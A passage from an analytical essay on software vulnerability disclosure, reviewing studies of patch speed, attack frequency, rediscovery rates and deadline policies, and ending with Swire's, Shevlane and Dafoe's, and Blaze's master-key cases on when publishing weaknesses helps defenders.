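The cost model only works if λ is above zero, and for a listed company the share price is an obvious place to look for evidence of this. Rahul Telang, who also worked on the patching study, and Sunil Wattal examined share prices in *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (2007). They used an event study, which compares a share's movement around an announcement with the movement predicted from the wider market. Vendors lost about 0.6% of their value, or around $860 million on average, each time a newspaper or a body such as CERT/CC reported a flaw in their products. The fall was larger for severe flaws and when the vendor had no patch ready. The patch result is the most relevant here because it gives vendors a reason to finish a patch before the news comes out.

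Investors probably no longer react like this. Across 75 flaw announcements from 2014, vendors' share prices fell only slightly on average, and the fall could have been chance. By then flaws were routine news. Willis wrote in 2025 that he hoped the industry agreed that the mere existence of flaws is "neither surprising nor alarming". If investors agree too, they learn little about a company from an announcement.

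Event studies are also easy to get wrong. Share prices swing more than usual around an event, and the prices of similar companies move together, so a test that ignores these patterns can mistake noise for an effect. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* corrected for both problems in data from 2012 to 2022 and found no statistically significant loss across the market. It studied companies that suffered attacks rather than vendors that sold flawed software, so it doesn't directly overturn Telang and Wattal's finding, but it does make their estimated drop of 0.6% look less reliable.

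Open-source projects are a useful comparison because many have no shareholders. Arora and colleagues found that open-source vendors patched faster than closed-source ones. *Is open source security a myth*, an investigation of 17 widely used packages, found no significant difference in how the two patched. Neither study found that open-source vendors were slower, so the share price can't be the only thing that gets flaws fixed. Maintainers presumably also care about their users and about what other programmers think of them.

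Governments can also press vendors to patch faster. Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, built a similar model of patch times from the US National Vulnerability Database, government security alerts and vendors' websites. Vendors gave priority to flaws that let attackers read or alter data over those that let them knock a system offline. They also patched faster under legislative pressure, so publication is only one way of raising λ. A law that holds vendors responsible for slow repairs could have some of the same effect without giving attackers anything. Europe's Cyber Resilience Act is too new to show whether its reporting duties speed up repair.

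### Fix times under a deadline

Most of the newer numbers come from Project Zero. Schoen (2022) went through the flaws that the team had reported from 2019 to 2021 and that vendors had since fixed. These are the average numbers of days to a fix, by the year of the report:

| Vendor | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 71 | 63 | 64 |
| Microsoft | 85 | 87 | 76 |
| Google | 49 | 22 | 53 |
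| Linux | 32 | 22 | 15 |
| All others | 63 | 54 | 29 |
| Overall | 67 | 54 | 52 |

Schoen also noted that only one flaw in 2021 exceeded both the deadline and the grace period, against an average of nine a year in the previous two years. He warned that the samples were small and that the team's choice of targets changes from year to year. The changing targets matter a lot for the row of other vendors, where the average fell by more than half but may cover different companies each year. Without that row, and with the other four vendors held at their 2019 shares of the reports, the average falls from about 68 days to 62. Vendors probably sped up over those years, but by less than the drop in the bottom row.

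These figures have no comparison group, since Project Zero sets a deadline for everyone. The closest substitute is the team's own past record. Project Zero compared flaws in the same target over seven years and reports that one vendor responded 40% faster. It also reports that another vendor doubled the regularity of its security updates in response to the policy. Holding the target constant removes Schoen's main worry. But the team chose which two vendors to mention, and software companies were getting better at handling security reports during those years anyway.

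The timing of fixes around the deadline is better evidence that vendors pay attention to it. Between February 2015, when the grace period began, and July 2025, Project Zero counted 1,927 flaws under the 90-day rule. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within the 90 days and 238 of the remaining 298 in the next 14 days. The team published the last 60 without a patch. On an average day, vendors fixed roughly 2% of the still-unpatched flaws before the deadline and 11% in the two weeks after it. Some rise is expected, because a patch that has been in progress for three months is often nearly finished, and the team grants the extra days only to vendors that commit to using them. But a fivefold jump suggests that companies plan their releases around the date.

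Release schedules seem to account for much of the delay. With open-source browsers, outsiders can see both when the developers changed the code and when users received the new version. In Schoen's data, the developers of Google's Chrome took about 5 days to write and publish a fix and another 25 to ship it. For WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari, the figures were 12 days and 61. Schoen suspected that Microsoft's monthly release schedule also explained its slow times. Pressure on the engineers can't shorten this delay much, though pressure on the company may lead it to ship more often, as it apparently did with the vendor that doubled its updates.

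The latest figures need to be read as carefully as Arora and colleagues' averages, because they make a small improvement look large. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* lists 37 flaws that the team reported from June to December 2025 and that vendors had fixed by the following March, with a median time to fix of 75 days. For flaws reported in 2026, the list of November 3 has 57 fixes and a median of 42 days. That median is biased towards quick fixes, because 44 other reports from 2026 were still open and within their deadline. A fairer comparison takes only the 46 flaws from 2026 whose 90 days had run out, and counts the six that still had no fix as slower than all the rest. The median is then about 70 days, compared with about 76 days for 2025 by the same method.

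All of these recent reports fall under Project Zero's trial of early announcements. In the cost model, announcing a flaw without its details is an attempt to raise λ without changing *L*, because customers learn whom to blame but attackers learn almost nothing. If this works, publicity could speed up repairs without the usual added risk of attack. So far the fix times show no sign of that. Flaws reported in 2025 took an average of 81 days to fix, compared with 52 in 2021. However, the team has since moved to chip drivers and media software, which may be slower to fix, and faster repair by the original vendor wasn't the trial's main aim.

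Schoen also thought that vendors might handle Project Zero's reports faster than other people's because they trust the team and know it will publish. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have put its reports ahead of others that had no deadline. It hopes that once more researchers set deadlines, vendors will rank flaws by impact and hire enough people to fix all the important ones in time. Until then, a vendor with a fixed number of engineers can meet one team's deadlines by letting other reports wait, and those delays won't appear in Project Zero's figures.

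## Are users safer once attackers are counted?

Faster patches make users safer only if publication adds few attacks, or if attackers probably knew about the flaw anyway. Researchers have tried to measure both.

### Attacks before and after publication

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, counted attacks on 14 honeypots, which are computers connected to the internet only to attract attackers. The honeypots recorded their traffic in nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. The researchers searched the recordings for known attacks on 328 randomly chosen flaws, some of which were still secret when the attack happened.

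The effect of disclosure on attacks isn't obvious in advance. If a share *n* of machines has the flaw and a share θ of users has installed the patch, an attack on a random machine succeeds with probability *n* × (1 − θ). Publishing the flaw makes an exploit easier to write, so more attackers try. A patch makes attacks less worthwhile as θ rises, but θ rises slowly, and attackers can use the patch to find the flaw.

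The main comparison sets changes in attacks on published flaws against changes in attacks on secret ones. By this method, publication added 0.74 attacks per machine per day. But that figure contains a sign error. Attacks on published flaws fell from an average of 2.24 a day in the third period to 0.28 in the fourth, and the table lists this fall of 1.96 as a rise. With the sign corrected, publication adds only about 0.25 attacks a day, and the reported benefit of patching a published flaw (0.48 fewer attacks a day) disappears. Even the 0.25 depends on a drop in attacks on secret flaws between the first two periods, and that drop is about as large as its standard error.

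In a separate regression that follows each flaw over time, there were 0.11 more attacks a day after publication and another 0.17 after the patch. Only 44 of the 328 flaws drew any attacks, and the honeypots recorded attempts rather than break-ins. Attacks plausibly increase at both points, but the data can't support a precise estimate of how much.

The first attack came an average of 40 days after a flaw became public without a patch, but 16 days after a flaw and its patch came out together. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang concluded that patches help attackers write exploits. The difference could also arise because vendors have patches ready for the most important flaws, which attackers also prefer.

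*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares full disclosure with more limited disclosure, which is closer to the choice that researchers face. The 2015 study found that after full disclosure, the risk of a first attack was higher, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the possible targets. According to a course summary from Temple University, the total volume of attacks stayed the same. Attackers moved earlier and then lost interest in the flaw sooner. Earlier attacks are still bad for users because fewer machines have been patched by then.

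### Flaws that attackers already had

Attacks on a secret flaw can go unnoticed for a long time. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) found a way to look for them afterwards. They worked at Symantec, an antivirus company that had logged the programs people downloaded on 11 million Windows computers, whether or not the programs seemed harmful. Once Symantec knew that a file exploited a particular flaw, Bilge and Dumitras could check whether anyone had downloaded that file before the flaw became public.

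They found 18 flaws that attackers had used in this way, 11 of which were not previously known as zero-days. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, with a range of 19 days to 30 months. Some probably lasted longer than measured, because the log only began in February 2008. The method also missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's analysts had already reported, partly because it couldn't trace attacks through websites or document files.

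Most of these attacks were small, however. For 15 of the 18 flaws, the malicious files had reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers before disclosure. Afterwards, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

Part of that rise comes from a change in what Bilge and Dumitras counted. Before disclosure they counted downloads of the malicious files, and afterwards they counted detections by antivirus software. That change could easily account for a doubling, but hardly for a 100,000-fold increase.

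Full disclosure also doesn't account for the whole rise. At least six of the 18 flaws became public on the second Tuesday of a month, when Microsoft releases its regular patches. Attacks can evidently surge even when the vendor has a patch ready, so coordinated disclosure gives users a way to protect themselves during a surge but doesn't prevent it.

Disclosure therefore ended some long-running attacks on a few chosen targets and started many more attacks on anyone who hadn't patched. Bilge and Dumitras didn't measure the damage, so their data can't show which was worse. Spying on one defense contractor for ten months might do more harm than infecting thousands of home computers.

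### Exploit code and the people who install patches

The best-known recent figures come from Kenna Security, which sells software that helps companies decide which flaws to fix first. It commissioned the Cyentia Institute, a data research firm, to study what happens when someone releases exploit code before a patch is available. *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6* (2020) covers 473 flaws that attackers had tried to use, out of more than 18,000 published in 2019. Attacks came an average of 47 days earlier when the exploit code preceded the patch. *Volume 7* (2021) drew on almost 60,000 flaws published over four years and put the difference at 98 days.

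Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* described the 47 days as a head start for attackers. But Cyentia timed each attack from the release of the patch, which exaggerates the effect. Suppose that exploit code for two flaws comes out on day 50 and attacks on both begin on day 80, but one vendor released its patch on day 40 and the other on day 70. The first flaw counts as "patch first", with attacks 40 days after the patch, and the second as "exploit first", with attacks only 10 days after the patch. Attackers seem to have moved 30 days faster on the second flaw, but only because its vendor released the patch 30 days later.

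Late patches probably account for some of the 47 or 98 days in this way. Users are still worse off when attacks begin before or soon after a patch, but the difference isn't a reliable measure of how much early exploit code speeds up attackers.

The 2021 volume says that Cyentia ruled out all other explanations. Cyentia did test one good objection, that exploit code might help security companies detect attacks that were happening anyway. Detection tools came more slowly when the exploit preceded the patch, and fewer than 0.2% of all detections came on the first day a tool was available. This is decent evidence against the objection, but the test doesn't address late patches or the possibility that people write exploits for the flaws attackers want most. That possibility also affects Cyentia's finding that flaws with public exploit code had almost 15 times as much attack activity as exploited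 flaws without it.

The evidence on urgency is more convincing. In the 2020 data, companies installed patches later when exploit code was released early, the opposite of what we'd expect if the code frightened them into acting. The pattern is the same in the 2021 volume, where flaws took an average of 63 days to fix when the exploit came before the patch and 53 days when the patch came first. Those averages count from the flaw's publication, so they include any wait for the patch. But the 2020 comparison starts when the patch is available, so a late patch can't explain that result. Publication puts pressure on vendors, but apparently not on their customers. This is the best evidence that Culp was right when he complained in 2001 that details of an attack didn't scare users into patching.

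Those customers are slow to patch in any case. In the 2020 data, companies took about a month to patch half of their affected machines and about five months to reach 80%. Kenna Security reported that companies closed half of their flaws in Google and Microsoft products in about 22 days, but took around 900 days for Linux and SAP software. It attributed the faster times partly to frequent automatic updates. The companies were ones whose patching Kenna's software tracked, so smaller organizations without such tools may well be slower.

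Users can have good reasons to delay installing patches. Bilge and Dumitras cite estimates that a typical Windows user had to manage 14 update systems, and that more than 10% of security patches had bugs. A hospital that tests a patch for three weeks before installing it may be making a reasonable choice, but it remains vulnerable to attack during that time.

### How often does someone else find the same flaw?

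The case for immediate publication depends on attackers already knowing about the flaw or soon finding it. Two studies from 2017 gave quite different estimates of how often separate people independently find the same flaw.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation report, draws on more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group collected between 2002 and 2016. It estimates the share of the underlying flaws that other people later found and made public. For a typical stockpile, that share was 0.87% after 90 days and 5.7% after a year. When the 14 years were treated as a single period, it was 40%. The exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years, although a quarter lasted less than about 18 months.

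*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws reported to the makers of Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two parties had reported it. The overall rediscovery rate was 12.7%, ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. An earlier count by Andy Ozment, based on Microsoft bulletins that credited more than one finder, gave just under 8%.

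The 12.7% is a corrected figure. In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged mistakes in the first version of the paper soon after it came out in July 2017. Many of the "duplicates" in Chrome's database were repeat reports from the same person or came automatically from Google's own testing system. Removing such errors and adding newly available records lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points. The revised paper still counts Google's testing system as an independent finder when somebody else also reported the flaw. This is reasonable because attackers can run similar tools.

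Much of the gap between the RAND and Harvard figures comes from who was looking for flaws. Bug hunters compete for rewards on the same popular products, often with the same automated tools, so they tend to find the same flaws. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who write exploits for private use look for different flaws and use different methods, such as reading the code by hand. The studies also define rediscovery differently. Herr and colleagues counted a second report to the vendor, while Ablon and Bogart required the flaw to become public.

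The contrast is sharper because the RAND flaws had more time to be rediscovered. A flaw reported to Google is usually fixed within months, and more than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. The flaws in the RAND collection stayed open for years, yet after a full year others had found and published only 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile.

Neither rate directly measures the chance that an attacker has the flaw. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out about the RAND study that critics of government secrecy worry most about rival agencies that find a flaw and also keep it secret. Those agencies don't report what they find, so they don't appear in either dataset. But many of the people who do appear are defenders, so the true figure could be higher or lower than the published ones.

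### Does finding flaws use them up?

The rate of independent discovery also affects whether it is worth looking for flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that are equally easy to find, and attackers find 10 of them a year. They then have a 10% chance of finding any particular flaw that year, and a researcher who gets 20 fixed removes a fifth of what attackers could use. If the program has 10,000 flaws, the chance falls to 0.1%, and fixing 20 removes only 0.2% of them. Publishing a flaw would then usually tell attackers about something they would never have found.

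Eric Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, published in 2005, argued that real software looked more like the second case. He found no clear evidence that years of finding and fixing flaws had left many fewer to find, and concluded that disclosure wasn't worthwhile. He set aside the claim that embarrassment leads vendors to write more secure software, because there was no good data for it. The later work on patching speed doesn't test that claim, since a vendor can patch quickly and still write insecure code.

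A year later, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter published evidence for depletion. They studied seven and a half years of flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for auditing their code. People reported flaws in the oldest parts of the code less and less often. The decline was slow, and these flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years.

Bilge and Dumitras note that Rescorla had a more limited dataset, which is a reason to give the OpenBSD result more weight. But that result comes from old code in an unusually careful project. A company that adds a million new lines each year may add flaws faster than anyone removes them. A falling number of reports can also mean that people aren't looking as hard. The safest conclusion is that finding flaws can reduce the number left when the code is fairly stable and somebody keeps looking.

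### When does immediate publication win?

Arora and colleagues estimate that a patch takes 28 days with instant disclosure and 63 with secrecy. A simple calculation with these estimates shows how the speed of repair trades off against attacks. Let *p* be the chance that attackers already have the flaw, and let one unit be the damage they do with it in a day. Let *k* be the factor by which publication multiplies this daily damage.

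Under secrecy, the expected damage before the patch is 63 × *p*. Under immediate publication it is 28 × *k*, because every attacker can now read about the flaw. Publication is better only if

28*k* < 63*p*, or *p* > 0.44*k*.

If publication increases daily damage by half, so that *k* is 1.5, it makes users safer only if the probability that attackers already have the flaw is at least 67%. If *k* is above 2.25, publication doesn't make users safer even when attackers certainly have the flaw (*p* = 1).

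For most flaws that researchers find, this is a strong argument against immediate publication. Suppose *p* is 22%, about the highest rate that Herr and colleagues found for any product. Then *k* would have to be below 0.5, which means publication would have to cut the daily damage by more than half. That can happen if most users switch off the faulty feature once they learn of the flaw, but Cyentia's data on patching gives little reason to expect such diligence. For flaws already under attack, *p* is 1, and whether publication makes users safer depends on *k*. The smallest increase in attacks that Bilge and Dumitras saw was a factor of 2, which is just under the limit, and the largest was far above it.

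Among other simplifications, the calculation assumes that damage ends on the day of the patch, although many machines stay vulnerable for months afterward. If the later damage is the same under both policies, leaving it out doesn't affect the comparison. But if early publication has given attackers time to perfect an exploit, the calculation makes publication look better than it is.

The assumption that daily damage jumps at once has the opposite effect, because it overstates the harm from publication. In the honeypot data from 2002 and 2003, the first attack on a published flaw without a patch came after 40 days on average, so a vendor that patched within 28 days would often have done so before the first attack. The longer attackers take to write an exploit, the smaller *k* is. The formula also considers one flaw at a time, so it leaves out the benefit of publication making a vendor more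 careful in future.

### Why a deadline can do better than either

The table adds an embargo with a deadline to the comparison, for a flaw with *p* = 0.1 and *k* = 5. These two values, the 45-day and 180-day patch times, and the rate of missed deadlines are illustrative.

| Policy | Calculation | Expected damage before the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication, patch on day 28 | 28 × 5 | 140 |
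| Secrecy, patch on day 63 | 63 × 0.1 | 6.3 |
| Secrecy, patch on day 180 | 180 × 0.1 | 18 |
| 45-day deadline, vendor always meets it | 45 × 0.1 | 4.5 |
| 45-day deadline, one vendor in 20 is 20 days late | 45 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 20 × 5 | 9.5 |

A deadline that vendors always meet works better than either extreme here. But missed deadlines do a lot of harm, because the finder has to publish an unpatched flaw. If one vendor in 20 misses the deadline, it is worse than secrecy when vendors would otherwise have patched by day 63, but much better when they would have taken 180 days. The 180-day comparison may be more realistic, because CERT/CC's own deadline had probably already sped up the patches behind the 63-day figure.

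Arora and Telang had developed a fuller model with Hao Xu in 2004. As Arora, Nandkumar and Telang summarize it, neither secrecy nor instant disclosure is the best policy, and a public body can get vendors to deliver patches sooner by shortening the embargo.

The numbers in the table can also help estimate how short the deadline should be. If a finder shortens the deadline by one day, each vendor that responds by patching a day earlier saves its users *p* in expected damage, while each vendor that still misses the deadline leaves its users publicly exposed for one more day, which adds *k* − *p*. If every vendor falls into one of these two groups, the change helps as long as the share that misses the deadline is below *p*/*k*, which is 2% when *p* = 0.1 and *k* = 5.

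Project Zero has published about 4.5% of its flaws before a patch was available. By this rough test, its deadline would be too strict for a flaw with *k* = 5, but about right if publication only doubled the damage. The team argues that its reports give attackers little help, which would mean that *k* is small. When attackers are already using a flaw, *p* is 1 and the acceptable share of missed deadlines rises tenfold, which supports Project Zero's seven-day rule for such flaws.

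## Under what conditions does exposure help defenders more than attackers?

The value of publishing a software flaw depends on how likely attackers are to know about it already and on how much publication helps them. Both vary a lot between kinds of secret. Peter Swire, a law professor and former chief counselor for privacy in the Clinton administration, wrote a paper in 2004 on how disclosure can both improve and harm security. In a post to the Full Disclosure mailing list, *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (Swire, 2004), he wrote that it is often wrong to say there is "no security through obscurity", as programmers do, or that "loose lips sink ships", as a Second World War slogan warned.

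### How long does a secret protect anything?

Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* describes how Swire rates a disclosure by how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, which gives four combinations. In Swire's open-source paradigm, attackers gain little because they could find the flaw anyway, while outside programmers help to fix it. In the military paradigm, the enemy gains a lot from learning a ship's route, and the public can't do anything to make the ship safer. Disclosure can also help both sides a great deal, as when the FBI shares a lead with the CIA and risks a leak to the suspects. If the information is already public, repeating it does little for either side.

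Swire's early draft *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001) uses the example of a pit covered with leaves to explain why software so often fits the open-source paradigm. The pit works well against the first trespasser but less well after many attacks, especially if the trespassers learn where it is and tell their friends. The owner can restore the surprise by filling in the pit and digging another elsewhere. So secrecy protects best when attacks are few, attackers learn little from each one and don't share what they learn, and the defender can easily change the defense.

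Popular software has almost none of these advantages. Swire imagined a program with twelve ways in, eleven of which make it freeze permanently. An attacker with a single copy has an 11 in 12 chance of ruining it. An attacker with plenty of copies can try each way in turn and will find the one that works after 6.5 attempts on average. Once he posts the answer online, everyone else gets in at the first attempt. If the maker could randomly change which way in works after every attempt, the attacker would need 12 attempts on average, which is a modest improvement. The bigger gain is that his success would not help the next attacker, who would again have only a 1 in 12 chance.

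This is also why cryptographers publish their algorithms but keep their keys secret. Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity* explained in response to Swire that a key is easy to change and, if it is random, the defender can calculate how hard it is to guess. A navy can't protect a troopship with encryption, so it has to rely on keeping the route secret.

Swire allowed for two important exceptions in computing. The first is surveillance, which secrecy can protect even against repeated attacks, because burglars who never see a hidden camera learn nothing about it however often they break in. The second is a flaw that remains after defenders have fixed everything they can. Publishing it would tell more attackers how to get in without suggesting any improvement. Early in the twentieth century, for instance, Europe's best codebreakers could read other countries' diplomatic messages fairly easily,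 and nobody had a fundamentally stronger code to switch to. Openness might slightly raise the chance of a breakthrough in such a case, but the defender would face more attacks in the meantime.

Security experts told Swire that knowledge of an attack often spreads surprisingly slowly among attackers, even when they can share it. For example, a "script kiddie", who follows instructions written by others, may have no idea what went wrong when step 23 fails. Swire took this as a reason to delay announcing a flaw until a patch exists. This evidence supports coordinated disclosure, but it comes from interviews, and Swire noted the lack of systematic research.

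The model is hard to apply without such research. Adam Shostack, a security specialist, objected in *Swire on Disclosure* that defenders have difficulty estimating how much attackers learn from each attack, and that they will make bad decisions if they guess too low. Swire agreed that the amount was often hard to estimate.

### Is computer security a different kind of problem?

On the mailing list, Dave Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, called the paper "academic fluff" by someone who had never written an exploit. He thought analogies between the physical world and information don't work at all. "Do you know if you got hacked today?" he asked. "Do you know if I stole your chair today?" Someone who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice.

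Aitel also found a mistake in the example of the freezing program. He explained a day later that a researcher completely controls his own copy and can restore it to an earlier state after every failure, so he never needs another. He added that Swire used "attack" for two different activities, studying a program for flaws and breaking into someone else's machine.

Swire (2004) replied that the paper offered reasons why the two fields often differ. Computer security often involves many attacks by people who learn from them and talk to each other. Some physical situations have those features too. He later said that Aitel had conceded the main point by observing that people can run a program as many times as they need. In *Security & Obscurity* (2004), Swire compared a firewall to the guards at a gate, since both screen outsiders, and do so more strictly when the threat is greater.

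Aitel was right about the example, but his correction strengthens Swire's conclusion. If the attacker can undo every failure, the traps only delay him, and secrecy about them is even less useful than Swire thought. Aitel's distinction between studying and breaking in matters more. A vendor learns nothing while somebody studies its program at home. With a web service, which Aitel accepted as one of the few exceptions, the researcher has to probe a machine whose owner can watch and block him. AI models divide in the same way, since anyone can study an open-weight model in private for as long as they like.

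The stolen chair suggests that Swire's list should also include whether defenders notice attacks. The zero-day attacks that Bilge and Dumitras studied often went on for months before disclosure. Defenders can't learn from attacks that nobody has seen, so publication helps them more in such cases. Attacks can go unnoticed outside computing too. For example, a tenant who secretly makes a master key to an apartment building leaves no trace. The conditions that defeat secrecy seem common in computing and rarer, but not absent, elsewhere.

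Aitel's stronger objection was that nobody could test the paper's claims. Swire didn't give numbers for his variables and, according to Aitel, never defined what "effective" secrecy meant. The model is a useful list of things to check, but it can't settle close cases.

### When should a government publish weaknesses?

Governments face the same choice about power grids, food supplies and chemical plants. After the attacks of September 2001, American agencies became much more secretive about them. Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, surveyed 186 homeland security officials, and 67% said the use of labels such as "sensitive but unclassified" had increased since 2000, while only five officials said it had decreased.

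Shapiro and Siegel used game theory to work out when releasing information makes the public safer. They began with general information, meaning data that might reveal a weakness the government doesn't know about. Releasing it helps both the government and terrorists find such weaknesses faster. They found that release is often the better choice when the government can draw on the rest of society more effectively than terrorists can use the data.

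Suppose defenders and attackers find weaknesses at the same constant rate, so defenders are first to find any given weakness half of the time. If releasing the data triples the defenders' rate and doubles the attackers', defenders come first 3/(3 + 2), or 60%, of the time. If it instead doubles the defenders' rate and triples the attackers', defenders come first only 40% of the time.

Shapiro and Siegel give a good example from border control. Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja used a government agency's published data on fingerprint readers to study the system that checks visitors to the United States. They found that terrorists could get past it by making their fingerprints harder to read. Their remedy, scanning more fingers when the prints were poor, worked even against terrorists who knew about it. By 2010 the government was adopting a version of it.

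Shapiro and Siegel treat weaknesses that the government already knows about separately, because publicizing them can pressure whoever has to pay for the repair. The owner of a chemical plant, like the software vendors Arora and colleagues describe, bears only part of the loss from an attack. He would pay to rebuild the plant but probably not for all of the neighbors' medical care, so he spends less on security than the public would want. Shapiro and Siegel credit public reports by congressional auditors with helping to overcome the nuclear industry's resistance to stricter security standards.

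Publication can also reveal that nobody has acted on a private warning. Wein and Yifan Liu described how terrorists could poison the American milk supply, and presented their findings to government and industry months before publishing them. Health officials still tried to stop the article. Shapiro and Siegel argue that this objection made sense only if the government knew the dairies hadn't fixed the problem. But the officials may have objected because they didn't know what the dairies had done. Either way, the private notice had given the industry time to act, much as an embargo does for a software vendor.

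All these weaknesses had fairly practical remedies. The calculation about the two searches also counts a weakness as fixed once defenders find it, which would be a serious mistake if they couldn't fix it.

### What decides who benefits?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, gave much more attention to whether defenders can fix the problem. They wrote after a 2019 dispute over the release of AI text generators, in which people on both sides borrowed arguments from software disclosure. They use the term "offense-defense balance of knowledge" for whether sharing a piece of knowledge helps attackers or defenders more.

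Publication gives attackers little help if they would soon have found the result themselves or heard it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe don't accept the related excuse that another researcher will soon publish it anyway. They think researchers should ask what they would want the whole field to do. This seems right. If ten laboratories each publish on the grounds that the other nine will, the excuse is true only because they all rely on it.

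Defenders may also already know about the risk. A warning is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses and someone has found one of them, but redundant when a technology has a single obvious misuse.

Attackers also benefit from a publication only if they can use it. Some contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without money, equipment and further knowledge. Knowledge meant for defense can help attackers too, since the design of a detector may show how to avoid detection.

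The attackers who gain most are therefore those who can use a result but couldn't have found it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this group the "Goldilocks zone". It falls between attackers who can't use the publication and those who don't need it. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, the group includes even very capable attackers. It can also include people with hardly any skill, if the publication comes with a program that anyone can run.

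What a researcher publishes also affects who gains. In AI, a new idea mostly helps skilled people who had nearly thought of it themselves. Code helps less skilled people, because experts could write their own from the paper. A trained model helps people who couldn't afford to train one. Advocates of release sometimes point out that hostile governments could repeat the work anyway, but Shevlane and Dafoe reply that many other wrongdoers have less talent and computing power.

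How much publication helps defenders depends largely on how many more people will then work on the problem and whether they can solve it. A mistake in one part of a system is easier to remove than a weakness in its basic design. Detecting an attack may be enough to stop or deter it, but some attacks overwhelm any defense. The solution also has to reach everyone who needs it. A website's owner can change its code for all visitors at once, whereas replacing physical locks requires work at every door.

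Shevlane and Dafoe think that most of these points favor disclosing software flaws. They are right that vendors can usually write a patch within weeks, but Kenna Security's data suggests that they are too optimistic about how patches spread. They also think attackers are likely to find a flaw independently, because flaws are easier to find than scientific results. But the measured rates of rediscovery are not very high, even for Android, where the rate was about one in five. The case for disclosing software flaws therefore depends mainly on the vendor's ability to repair them.

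Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research will harm security more often than publishing software flaws does, partly because AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch. They considered only deliberate misuse and left out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and public oversight, so a publication that harms security by their analysis could still be worthwhile.

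### The master key

Many offices, dormitories and apartment buildings have locks that open with either the tenant's own key or a master key that opens every door. In *Cryptology and Physical Security* (2002), Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher at AT&T Labs, showed how to turn a tenant's key into a master key. He treated the lock like a computer system in which an ordinary user tries to gain an administrator's powers.

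A key opens this kind of lock by lifting a row of metal pins to the right heights. In a master-keyed lock, a pin can have two right heights, one for the tenant's key and one for the master. Someone with a tenant's key can make copies that differ at one position, and try the other heights there. If the lock opens at a different height, that height belongs to the master key. Repeating this at every position reveals the whole master key.

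A lock with six pins and seven possible heights for each has 7⁶, or 117,649, possible keys. But the attacker can test each pin separately, so he needs at most 6 × 6 = 36 trials. In terms of Swire's variables, he can attack as often as he likes, and he learns something every time.

Blaze warned in a January 2003 notice, *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability*, that the attack needed only a metal file and a few blank keys. It took little skill, left no evidence and didn't require suspicious behavior. A witness quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Master Keys Vulnerable* saw Blaze do it in two or three minutes at a conference and then guide a graduate student through it in five or six.

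Schwartz (2003) reported the discovery in *The New York Times* on January 23, and many locksmiths were furious. Blaze later recalled that they were less upset about the flaw than about an outsider making it public. Some of them had known about it. Blaze wrote in an essay on the affair that he had "re-discovered" the flaw, and that locksmiths, criminals and college students must have worked it out long before. The day after the *Times* story, Len Sassaman (2003) wrote to a cryptography mailing list that he was fairly certain locksmithing journals had already published it.

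Schneier (2003) took Blaze's side in *Locks and Full Disclosure*. He wrote that locksmiths and criminals had known the technique for over a century, and that in 1994 a thief had made his own master key to a set of safe-deposit boxes and stolen $1.5 million in jewels. Several lock designs resisted the attack, but they were uncommon because customers didn't know they needed them. Schneier accused locksmiths of knowingly selling a flawed product. A 2006 article by Swire, summarized in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, explains this kind of behavior more generally. Sellers decide what to disclose partly by what helps them against competitors, which can differ from what makes the public safest.

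The locksmiths had a better case against disclosure than most software vendors, because nobody could send out a patch for a lock. Blaze admitted there was "no simple or completely effective countermeasure" short of giving up master keys. A building manager who did that would have to change the locks by hand and carry a separate key for every door.

Schneier's evidence also doesn't show that publication made little difference to attackers. The 1994 theft shows that one criminal knew the method, but many people who could have used it had probably never heard of it. They included tenants, students and employees who had a key and could follow instructions, the middle group that Shevlane and Dafoe describe. Publication probably helped people choosing new locks and, at least for a while, endangered people who already had the old ones.

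Blaze had no good way to avoid this by giving notice privately. No single vendor could write a repair, and a warning to every building manager would have leaked. Swire had likewise argued in 2001 that if Microsoft tried to tell only authorized people how to fix a flaw in its email program, attackers would soon hear about it too, because so many people would need to know.

### Four kinds of knowledge compared

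Shevlane and Dafoe compare the master-key weakness with software flaws, research on pathogens and 1960s work on uranium enrichment. They mostly ask whether a cheap and effective defense exists. The table adds their other factors, using rough judgments where there are no measurements.

| Factor | Software flaw | Master-key weakness | Research on making a new virus | Uranium enrichment in the 1960s |
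|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Sometimes | Some already had | Few could | Some states, after years of work |
| Can they use it once they read it? | Yes, if they can write or obtain an exploit | Yes, within minutes | Only with laboratory skills and equipment | Only with a state's resources |
| Who works on a defense? | The vendor, often helped by outsiders | Lock makers and building owners | Vaccine and drug researchers | Governments |
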